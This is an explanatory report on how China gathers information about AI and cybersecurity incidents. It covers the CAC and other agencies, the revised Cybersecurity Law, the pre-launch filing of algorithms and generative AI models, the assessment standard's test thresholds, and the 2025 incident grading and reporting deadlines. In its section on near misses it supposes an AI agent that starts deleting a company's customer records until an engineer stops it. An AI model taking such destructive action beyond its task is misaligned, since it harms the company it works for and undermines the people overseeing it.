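# How China collects reports of AI and cybersecurity incidents, and what it could share abroad

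## The agencies, laws and terms involved

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel's usefulness will depend partly on what Chinese officials learn about AI failures in China.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm. China has no single register of such events. Companies submit details of certain algorithms and AI services to the state before launch, report cybersecurity incidents, and notify officials of prohibited content and software flaws. Standards bodies publish voluntary guidance, and research institutes test models. Much of the system grew out of cybersecurity law, so its terms and agencies come from that field.

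### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI services. It belongs to both the state and the Communist Party. NPC Observer's chart of the central government, *State Council AKA Central People's Government* (2023), lists the CAC as the same body as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party organ. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes how this happened. The State Council, China's cabinet, set up the CAC's predecessor in 2011 to manage online content. That body merged with the office of a Party leading group in 2014, and a reorganisation in 2018 placed the combined body directly under the Party's Central Committee. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and privacy to its work.

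The Party connection gives the CAC more political weight than an ordinary ministry, as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) notes. It also makes the agency harder to observe. DigiChina found in 2022 that the CAC published neither its budget nor the annual report on open government information required of administrative agencies. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion that year, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Incident information that reaches the CAC therefore may not become public.

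CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, does technical work on attacks and outages. The 2018 reorganisation moved it from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) to the CAC, according to the US-China Business Council (2021). MIIT still regulates telecommunications. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates cybercrime. Both ministries are regular departments of the State Council.

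The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 and revised from January 2026, divides oversight among several agencies. In *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Article 9 makes the cyberspace authorities responsible for overall coordination, while the telecommunications regulator, the police and other agencies supervise within their own fields. These regulators have the power to compel reports. Article 27 requires "network operators" to report cybersecurity incidents to the "relevant main oversight departments". Network operators include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, and so almost every company that offers an AI product online. Article 27 does not list the departments, leaving more detailed rules to specify who receives which report. If officials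 at provincial level or above discover an incident themselves, Article 58 lets them summon the operator's legal representative or the person in charge.

Three other bodies matter for AI but have no such power under the law, which does not mention them. No one has to send information to CNCERT/CC unless a regulator issues a rule requiring it. TC260, the national technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards and many AI standards, can recommend that companies report something but cannot order them to. It sits under the CAC, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that China presents abroad as its counterpart to an AI safety institute, has to rely on what its members find or what companies volunteer.

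### Anquan: safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, while "security" means protection from attackers. Translators have to choose one, so translations of the same text differ in which word they use.

English translations of *anquan* vary between "safety" and "security". Under Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, the state is to strengthen *anquan jianguan* of AI, in the Chinese wording quoted by Jin (2026) in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*. CSET translates this as "security supervision", while Xinhua's English-language report, *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), has "safety supervision". The newsletter AI Safety in China (2025), from the research organisation Concordia AI, uses "safe/secure" in translating a slogan from an essay by the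 minister of state security.

The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as "security" in "cybersecurity" (*wangluo anquan*, literally "network *anquan*") and as "safety" in the title of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The English title of a Chinese document therefore doesn't reliably show whether it concerns hackers, malfunctioning models or both.

Article 76 of China's Cybersecurity Law defines cybersecurity as the ability to guard against attacks, illegal use and accidents, so that networks run stably and the integrity, secrecy and availability of their data are protected. Because the definition includes accidents, an operator could have a cybersecurity incident without an attacker, for example when a faulty update takes down a hospital's network. But the definition is about networks and data, so it is much less clear that a cybersecurity incident has occurred if a medical chatbot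 gives a patient the wrong dose while every server works normally.

### Four kinds of information

A Chinese company that plans to offer a chatbot to the public may have to make a filing (*bei'an*) before launch, submitting required information about the algorithm or service to the CAC. The CAC then records the filing or sends it back. A filing describes how the company expects the system to work, since the public has not yet used it.

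Before launch, the company's engineers measure how often the chatbot gives prohibited or dangerous answers. This test result shows how a model behaved under conditions the testers chose, and a bad result does not mean that anyone was harmed. The Cybersecurity Law has no general requirement to give such results to the government. The closest duty, in Article 40, applies to operators of critical information infrastructure, which means systems the state has designated as vital, such as those in energy, finance or transport. These operators must test the security of their networks at least once a year and submit the results with their plans for improvement. The duty does not cover the answers of an AI model.

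After launch, an outside researcher finds a software flaw that would let one user read another's conversations. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers such a flaw to act immediately to fix it, and to promptly inform users and report to the authorities. The report to the authorities is a vulnerability report. These duties start when the provider discovers the flaw, even if nobody has exploited it.

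An attacker then uses the flaw to copy thousands of conversations. Article 27 now requires the company to activate its emergency plan, take remedial measures and file an incident report. Unlike the other three, an incident report describes an actual event, with a time, consequences and a cause that may still be unknown.

A near miss is a dangerous event or test result that could have caused harm but did not. Imagine that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, starts to delete a company's customer records and an engineer stops it in time. Engineers can often learn as much from such a case as from a real loss. The Cybersecurity Law has no category for it, and the duty in Article 27 begins when an incident occurs. Some near misses could still reach the authorities under other provisions:

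- If the cause was a defect in a network product or service, the provider may have to report it under Article 24.
- If personal information was at stake, Article 44 covers leaks, damage or losses that "may have occurred" as well as confirmed ones.
- When the risk of incidents rises, Article 56 allows provincial and higher authorities to require departments, institutions and personnel to collect and report information.

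The agent in the example might not fall under any of these, because the engineer prevented the loss and an AI model's poor judgement is not obviously a "security defect" under Article 24.

### Which documents are binding

The documents that set China's AI rules differ greatly in legal force, and English-language accounts don't always distinguish between them. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

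| Document | Who issues it | Example | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| Departmental measure | The CAC or a ministry, alone or jointly | 2025 Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Yes, within the limits of higher law |
| National standard | The state standardisation authority, often from a TC260 draft | Standards on labelling AI-generated content | If the standard is mandatory, or if a law or measure requires compliance |
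| Practice guide | TC260 | Guidance on a particular technical task | No |
| Framework document | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No |

The State Council's administrative regulations rank between statutes and departmental measures. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), a decision on how agencies make rules, bars departmental rules from adding to the obligations of citizens or organisations without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. It also bars departments from using such rules to enlarge their own powers. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the CAC issued in September 2025 (the 2025 Measures), have that basis in Article 27, which requires reporting "in accordance with regulations". If the CAC wanted companies to report every harmful AI failure, including those that leave networks and data untouched,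 it would need a basis other than Article 27.

The status of the CAC's rules in this hierarchy used to be uncertain. Departmental rules come from State Council agencies, and DigiChina pointed out in 2022 that the CAC did not seem to be one. In March 2023, the National People's Congress revised the Legislation Law, which governs lawmaking, to allow institutions designated by statute to issue departmental rules alongside the ministries. This appears to settle most of the doubt in the CAC's favour.

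Many Chinese national standards are only recommendations. Articles 11 and 24 of the Cybersecurity Law oblige companies to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, but a recommended standard becomes compulsory only if another rule makes it so. Practice guides are quicker to produce than standards and have even less authority.

A document at the bottom of the table can still show where regulation is heading. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and four months later released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States does.

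### From the 2017 law to the AI clause

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the Cybersecurity Law on 7 November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. The law established a duty to report incidents, and what is now Article 55 directs the cyberspace authorities to write emergency plans that grade incidents by the degree of harm and the extent of their effects. In 2017 the CAC's Party office issued a national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents that set four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major.

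The law also governs how officials may use the information they receive. The CAC coordinates the collection and analysis of this information and controls the release of warnings (Article 53). It is also meant to promote sharing among regulators, operators of critical infrastructure, research institutions and security firms (Article 41). Under Article 32, the authorities may use information from their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity, and officials who use it for anything else face disciplinary action. Article 47 bars officials from disclosing personal information or trade secrets. These rules give a company that reports a breach some legal protection, but how much depends on how broadly officials interpret "safeguarding cybersecurity".

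In February 2025, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised national emergency plan that added AI safety to the risks for officials to monitor. This is the general plan for disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order. It is separate from the 2017 cybersecurity plan and much wider in scope.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's group of 24 top officials, held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. The official summary called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". AI Safety in China described this as one of the most specific references to AI safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to then. A study session has no legal force, but ministries and the drafters of laws treat it as a statement of priorities.

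Six months later, on 28 October 2025, the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the CAC's Party office as one of the two principal drafters. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen supervision and "risk monitoring and assessment". This put AI risk monitoring in a national statute, but only as a general commitment by the state. Article 20 does not define an AI incident, set a deadline or instruct companies to do anything.

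For reporting, the higher fines in the same amendment may matter more. The old maximum for an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties was 100,000 yuan (about US$14,300), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Under the new Article 61, an operator that fails to meet its obligations under Article 27, including the duty to report, can be fined up to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the failure or if harm results. The maximum rises to 2 million yuan for severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, and to 10 million yuan for exceptionally severe ones, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The Library of Congress describes the top tier as applying to operators of critical infrastructure, but the wording of Article 61 covers ordinary network operators too. The law attaches no penalty to Article 20.

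## Filing algorithms and AI models before launch

China has two filing systems for AI, both run by the CAC. They are easy to confuse because the second uses the first's legal procedure. The first, for algorithms, dates from March 2022 and covers software that recommends, ranks or generates online content. The second, for generative AI services, began under rules that took effect in August 2023 and covers chatbots, image generators and similar products that a company offers to the public. A single product can fall under both.

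If a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot app, it has to go through each filing system in turn.

### The algorithm filing

The first set of rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), covers five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or make dispatching decisions, such as which courier gets an order. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun, gives news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and online shopping as typical cases.

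Only providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rules define these phrases. They suggest services through which many people receive or spread information, so they are more likely to cover a public chatbot than a payroll tool, but the CAC has wide discretion.

A second regulation extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for synthetic media, from 10 January 2023. The official text on the State Council's website lists question-and-answer dialogue among the techniques covered, along with face swapping and text-to-speech. Article 19 places the duty on both the service provider and its "technical supporters", who supply the technology behind the service. The Guangzhou company therefore has to file its chatbot's algorithm, and would still have to if it only supplied the algorithm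 for another firm's app.

The company files on a website that opened on 1 March 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two stages. The company first submits information about itself. Once officials approve this, it enters the basic facts about the algorithm and the product that uses it. The main documents are a signed undertaking, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text it proposes to make public.

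Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, the company must file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, so the filing can legally come after launch. The cyberspace authorities then have 30 working days to grant the filing or explain why the documents are incomplete. Article 25 makes completeness the only condition. The rules deal with safety separately. Article 27 requires the company to carry out a security assessment, and Article 28 lets the authorities conduct their own and set a deadline for fixing problems.

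### The generative AI filing

The legal basis for the second system is surprisingly thin. Article 17 of the 2023 rules, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers of services with public opinion properties to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 algorithm rules. Read literally, this adds little to the algorithm filing. In practice the authorities have developed a separate and much more demanding procedure, which the Guangzhou guide calls "large model filing". For the company in the example, it works as follows:

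1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and a list of assessment points.
3. It assesses the model in-house, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. The provincial office receives the documents and the test accounts.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the provincial office forwards the case to the CAC.
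6. The CAC reviews the documents and the technology a second time. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start the filing again.

The documents describe the service's functions, the algorithm, the training data and how the company moderates content. The company also submits its security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for the workers who label training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It has to provide two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one with them off. The unfiltered account lets officials see what the model itself produces, which ordinary users of the app cannot do and the algorithm filing does not allow.

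The guide sets no deadline for either review. The 30-working-day limit in the algorithm rules, about six weeks, starts only once the documents are complete. In Beijing, where companies had filed 216 models by February 2026, officials said one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

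A company whose app directly calls someone else's filed model, for example through an application programming interface (API), only has to register the app with the local cyberspace office. Registration doesn't require a security assessment report. A company that runs its own modified copy of a model seems to need the full filing, since registration is for direct calls to a model already on file.

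### What the security assessment measures

The most detailed account of the assessment is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The drafters translated *anquan* as "security" in their own English title, but CSET chose "safety" because the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. The drafting organisations included CNCERT/CC, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei.

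The standard is only recommended, but its introduction links it to filing and registration, and its methods require the same keyword lists and test questions that companies submit under the Guangzhou guide. A company that ignored the standard would probably find the filing difficult.

An appendix sets out 31 risks in five groups, with different amounts of testing for each:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
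|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, terrorism or pornography | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | None | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as harm to health or privacy | 7 | None | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | None | 20 |

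The company in Guangzhou needs at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions in total. The minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the rest. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. This discourages companies from trying to pass the test with a model that declines every sensitive question. The company should update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly.

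For a model to pass, at least 90% of its sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks before any filtering. A model can therefore meet the standard even if one in ten of its answers contains prohibited or harmful content, which the company's filters then have to catch.

The limits for training data are stricter. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company checks a sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it has to leave the source out. It checks each source again after collection. It then filters all the data, and an assessor examines at least 4,000 items by hand for each type, such as text or images. At least 96% of these have to be acceptable. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample has to pass. The company also needs records of where its data came from, including licences for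 open datasets, contracts for purchased data and proof of consent for any user conversations it trained on.

These tests mostly measure what a model writes in reply to a question. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems, or AI agents that act against their instructions. An assessor could put some of these under "endangering national security" or harm to health, but the company does not have to write questions about them. The last group in the table, which comes closest to an ordinary malfunction, covers answers that grossly contradict scientific knowledge in medicine, psychological counselling, finance, automatic control and critical infrastructure. A medical chatbot that recommended a wrong dose would fail on this point.

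Many companies may not follow the whole standard. CSET notes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

### What the public sees and what the regulator holds

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. They came from some of China's largest internet companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined them for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. Most public entries were a single page with six short answers. For example, the social media company Weibo described its list of trending searches as a sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du thought an outsider could have guessed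 this.

Sheehan and Du then read the user manual on the filing website, which contained screenshots of the forms. Companies had to name and give the source of every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the algorithm. They also had to state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment as a PDF. The public versions of the filings contained none of this. The manual showed only the headings of other sections, including one on risks and how the company prevents them. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed they did.

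It was also unclear what officials could do with the material. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. The meeting took place before the generative AI filing existed. Provincial offices now test models themselves, so the authorities must have gained some technical capacity since then, although the published rules do not show how thorough these tests are.

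The CAC publishes a list of filed generative AI services and updates it regularly. Apps already on the market must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Only the company and the authorities have the assessment report, the keyword list, the test questions and the official test results. Both sets of rules require the officials involved to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, which will also affect what China could pass to a foreign government.

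### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions that call a filed model, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. Companies added 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025.

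The types of service being filed have also changed. Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence. So running a model on the user's own device doesn't exempt it from filing. The 133 new filings in September and October included three more phone services and one service that imitates human interaction, a category that has had its own rules since July.

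Algorithm filings appear in separate batches. One batch in August 2024 listed 487 synthetic-media algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024). Adding the two sets of figures together would not give the number of AI products in China, because one product can use several algorithms and can appear in both systems.

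### Enforcement against unfiled services

The fines for not filing are small. Under Article 31 of the algorithm rules, a provider that misses the filing first receives a warning and a correction order. If it refuses to comply, or if the case is serious, the authorities suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about US$1,430 to US$14,300), unless a statute sets another penalty. A company that obtained its filing with false documents loses the filing and, in serious cases, faces the same range of fines. The 2023 Measures set no fines of their own. They refer to other laws and, where those have no provision, allow the authorities to order a provider to suspend its service.

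Losing access to customers is probably a bigger threat. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires app stores to check whether synthetic-media apps have completed their security assessments and filings, and to reject or remove those that break the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

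The CAC has since acted on a much larger scale. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that by July 2026, the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. Unfiled services may be only some of those products, and the CAC may count products differently in its filing figures. Still, the number of non-compliant products is more than six times the 2,200 services and apps that had completed a filing or registration by October, which suggests that many AI products reach the Chinese market without appearing on the CAC's lists.

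### What has to be recorded after launch

Once the Guangzhou chatbot is online, the filing rules require very little new information:

| Event | Duty under the filing rules and the standard |
|---|---|
| Filed information changes | Update the filing within 10 working days |
| The company adds a new function with public opinion properties | Carry out a security assessment |
| The company makes an important update to the model | Repeat the safety assessment in-house |
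| The chatbot fails and harms a user | No new filing |
| The company closes the service | Cancel the filing within 20 working days |

The rules don't make clear when a model update counts as a change in the filed information. The filing includes the self-assessment, so one could argue that a new version with different test results makes the filing out of date. But the standard does not call for the company to send its new assessment to the CAC, and it does not define which updates are "important".

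The CAC's figures suggest that companies rarely record changes. The agency announced only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list. AI companies revise their models far more often than that, so most revisions probably don't lead to a changed entry. A changed filing can also concern where a service is available rather than how the model behaves. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November case in which Apple Intelligence completed a filing to cover tablets and laptops as well as phones.

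Withdrawals are even harder to see. A company that closes a service has to cancel its filing, but Article 24 does not require it to give a reason. A chatbot closed because it had harmed people would leave the same record as one closed for lack of money. The published totals may not reflect cancellations either. The CAC announced 48 new filings and 46 new registrations for January and February 2026, which brought the totals to 796 and 481, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Those totals equal the end-of-2025 totals plus the new entries, so either nobody cancelled anything in those two months or the CAC counts every service that has ever filed, including those that no longer exist.

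A failure by itself doesn't trigger any step in the filing process. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice for a week and the company then retrained it, the company could leave its filing unchanged. Other rules require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, but those reports are separate from the filing.

Companies collect information that would help an investigation. The standard calls for continuous monitoring of what users type, emergency procedures for the model, and a channel for complaints. For models that run on a device, it also requires safety logs that the device can upload or export. These records stay with the company until an official has a reason to inspect it and asks for them. Under Article 19 of the 2023 Measures, a provider must then explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and supply the technical help and data that the inspectors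 need.

### Models outside the system

The 2023 Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for months, for instance as a coding or research agent, without filing it. If the agent damaged the company's systems, the CAC would have no filing for that model. The Measures also would not cover a Chinese company that offered a model only to customers abroad.

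It is less clear whether open-weight models must be filed. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Article 22 counts providing generative AI through an API as a service, but it doesn't mention downloads. Only publishing the weights is not obviously providing a service that generates content, so it probably doesn't require a generative AI filing. Anyone who then used the weights to run a public chatbot in China, including the developer, would have to file the chatbot.

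The algorithm filing requirement arguably does apply to the developer of a published model. The deep synthesis rules also cover "technical supporters", and the CAC could treat the developer as supporting every service built on the model. This reading is more plausible when the developer supplies a known customer than when strangers download the model. Either way, the authorities would have trouble finding out who was running a copy and how they had changed it.

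### Content control and an inventory of models

Critics can reasonably describe the system as content control. Of the 31 risks, 17 concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination, and only those 17 need keyword lists and questions that the model should refuse. Sheehan and Du compared the algorithm filings with model cards, the short documents in which many developers describe a model's uses and limits. The filings concentrate on security, as the government defines it, while model cards concentrate on performance, often across different groups of people, and are written for experts and the general public. On this reading, a complete filing shows that a chatbot probably won't embarrass the Party, but gives little information about whether the chatbot could help someone attack a power grid.

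The system also gives the Chinese government a list of more than a thousand generative AI services, with the companies responsible for them, their training data and their test results, which few governments have. Sheehan and Du similarly expected the early algorithm filings to show the CAC what it did not know and to provide a structure for further demands. The generative AI filing went much further, since officials now test a model with its filters off. They could use the same access to test for dangerous capabilities, although the published requirements give no sign that they do.

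Both descriptions are accurate, but the inventory matters more for handling incidents. If researchers found a way to make a popular filed model reveal other users' conversations, the CAC could identify the company behind the model, look for registered apps that depend on it, and demand technical explanations under Article 19. The content tests alone would give it much less useful information. The inventory would be least useful for an internal model or a modified copy of an open-weight one, which may have no entry. Even for a filed model, the CAC would first have to learn about the flaw from the company, a researcher or its own monitoring.

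## Reporting a cybersecurity incident under the 2025 measures

The authorities learn about serious attacks, data leaks and outages at running AI services mainly through incident reports, and the 2025 Measures set out how companies must make them. The CAC published a draft in December 2023 and issued the final text on 11 September 2025, which took effect on 1 November. The 14 articles cover the process from the discovery of an incident to a review report after it is over, and an annex sorts incidents into four grades.

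The Measures apply to every network operator in China, including foreign companies that provide online services there, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Unlike the filing rules, the Measures do not exempt companies that use AI only internally. A developer with no public product still owns and manages networks, so it must report any serious breach of them.

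### What counts as an incident

Article 12 defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks and information systems, or the data or business applications in them, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be a human mistake, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect in hardware or software, or an outside event such as an earthquake. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* gives a typical case, in which hackers break into a company's network, steal customer information and publish it.

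The 2025 measures add the words "business applications", which do not appear in the 2023 draft that the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China's top cyber regulator is planning to request companies…*. A software fault that takes a chatbot offline could therefore count as an incident even if no data leaks. Near misses and dangerous answers from a working chatbot probably still do not count, just as they do not under the Cybersecurity Law.

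The second part of the definition excludes many small security problems. An employee who opens a colleague's files without permission has breached the company's security, but this has no effect on the country or the economy. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) contrasts this definition with the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025. Those regulations also cover risks that have not yet caused harm, such as a security flaw in a product that threatens national security or the public interest. A company has 24 hours to report such a risk, but at most four hours to report an incident under the 2025 Measures.

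### The four grades

The annex first describes each grade in general terms. For example, an incident that interrupts an important system and clearly reduces its efficiency counts as relatively major. The annex then lists conditions that usually place an incident in a grade. The figures below are minimums, so an incident that exactly meets one falls in the corresponding grade.

| Condition | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
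|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan (about US$700,000) | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical infrastructure loses its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| People whose essential services are disrupted | 100,000, or 30% of a city's population | 1 million, or 50% of a city's population | 10 million, or 50% of a province's population |
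| Government or key news website is down | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Illegal content stays on a hacked site's home page | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Illegal content stays on another page of the site | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Users forward the illegal content on social media | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Users view or click on the illegal content | 10,000 times | 100,000 times | 1 million times |

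An incident needs to meet only one of a grade's conditions to get that grade, and if it qualifies for several grades, it gets the highest. Essential services include water, electricity, gas, oil, heating, transport, medical care and shopping. The website conditions also depend on whose site it is. A website outage is particularly major only if it affects the portal of a government or Party body at provincial level or above, or a key central news site.

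The last four rows apply when an attacker has altered a website or online platform. Cyberspace and police authorities at the provincial level or above can also decide for themselves that illegal content has spread widely enough for a given grade. If a hacker took over an AI company's platform and used it to publish banned material, 10,000 views would make the incident relatively major.

English-language summaries contain a few wrong figures. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million people as the threshold for disrupted services at both of the top two grades, but Latham & Watkins and the Chinese text of the draft's grading annex give 1 million for the major grade. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025) lists the draft's limits of 30 minutes and two hours for relatively major infrastructure outages, which the CAC cut to 10 and 30 minutes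 in the final version.

Some leaks are serious because of what the data is about. Chinese law protects two categories of data. "Important data" is data whose loss could harm national security or the public interest, and "core data" is a smaller and more sensitive group. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) interprets the annex to mean that any leak of important data is at least "relatively major" and any leak of core data is at least "major". Morgan Lewis's translation is a little narrower, since the leak must also threaten national security and social stability. A company would be unwise to rely on this difference, because the state puts data in these categories when it expects a leak to be dangerous.

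None of the numerical conditions counts deaths or injuries. A fault in a hospital's computer system that killed three patients would be relatively major only if it met another condition, such as the length of an infrastructure outage, or if officials used the final item in the list. That item covers other incidents that seriously threaten national security, public order, the economy or the public interest. It gives the authorities a lot of discretion but gives companies little guidance in the first few hours. The annex follows GB/T 20986-2023, a recommended national standard for grading cybersecurity incidents. TC260 has separate, non-binding guidance for AI incidents.

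The lowest grade, general, has no numerical conditions. It includes everything else that poses "a certain threat" to the same interests.

### Which incidents companies must report

Law firms disagree on whether general incidents are reportable. Latham & Watkins argues that the deadlines do not depend on the grade, so a company would technically have four hours to report even a general incident. Morgan Lewis and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the duty to report starts at the relatively major grade. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun agrees with them, stating outright in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* that general incidents do not trigger the duty.

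Article 4 supports the majority view that reporting starts at the relatively major grade. In *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, China Law Library's English translation of all 14 articles, the operator must first assess an incident against the annex and then report "any major, critical or significantly critical incident", the translator's names for the top three grades. The 2023 draft set the same threshold.

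A company very likely does not have to report a general incident under the Measures. Latham & Watkins' reading has some support in Article 2, which requires operators to report cybersecurity incidents and doesn't mention grades. But Article 2 requires them to report "under these procedures", and the procedure in Article 4 covers only the top three grades.

A leak that affected 900,000 people would normally fall below the threshold, unless it met another condition, such as causing a loss of 5 million yuan. The company could still have to report it under other rules. Mayer Brown points out that industry regulators can require reports of smaller incidents, and Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers leaks of personal information, does not include grades.

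### Deadlines for companies and agencies

The deadline and the recipient depend on what kind of operator has the incident:

| Operator | First report goes to | Operator's deadline | Agency's deadline for passing on major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The department that protects infrastructure in its sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes, to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security |
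| Central Party or state body, or a unit directly under one | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour, to the national CAC |
| Any other network operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour, to the national CAC |

Most AI companies are in the last row, where the provincial office also informs other departments at its own level. The authorities notify companies that run critical infrastructure, so companies don't have to work out whether they do.

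Only operators of critical infrastructure have to make their first report within one hour. A 30-minute limit applies to the agencies that receive those reports, and it starts when the report arrives, as Mayer Brown explains. The other one-hour limits also apply to agencies. An ordinary company always has at least four hours under the Measures, although it should report "promptly" and not wait for the deadline. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* incorrectly says that all network operators have to report serious incidents within one hour and the most critical ones within 30 minutes.

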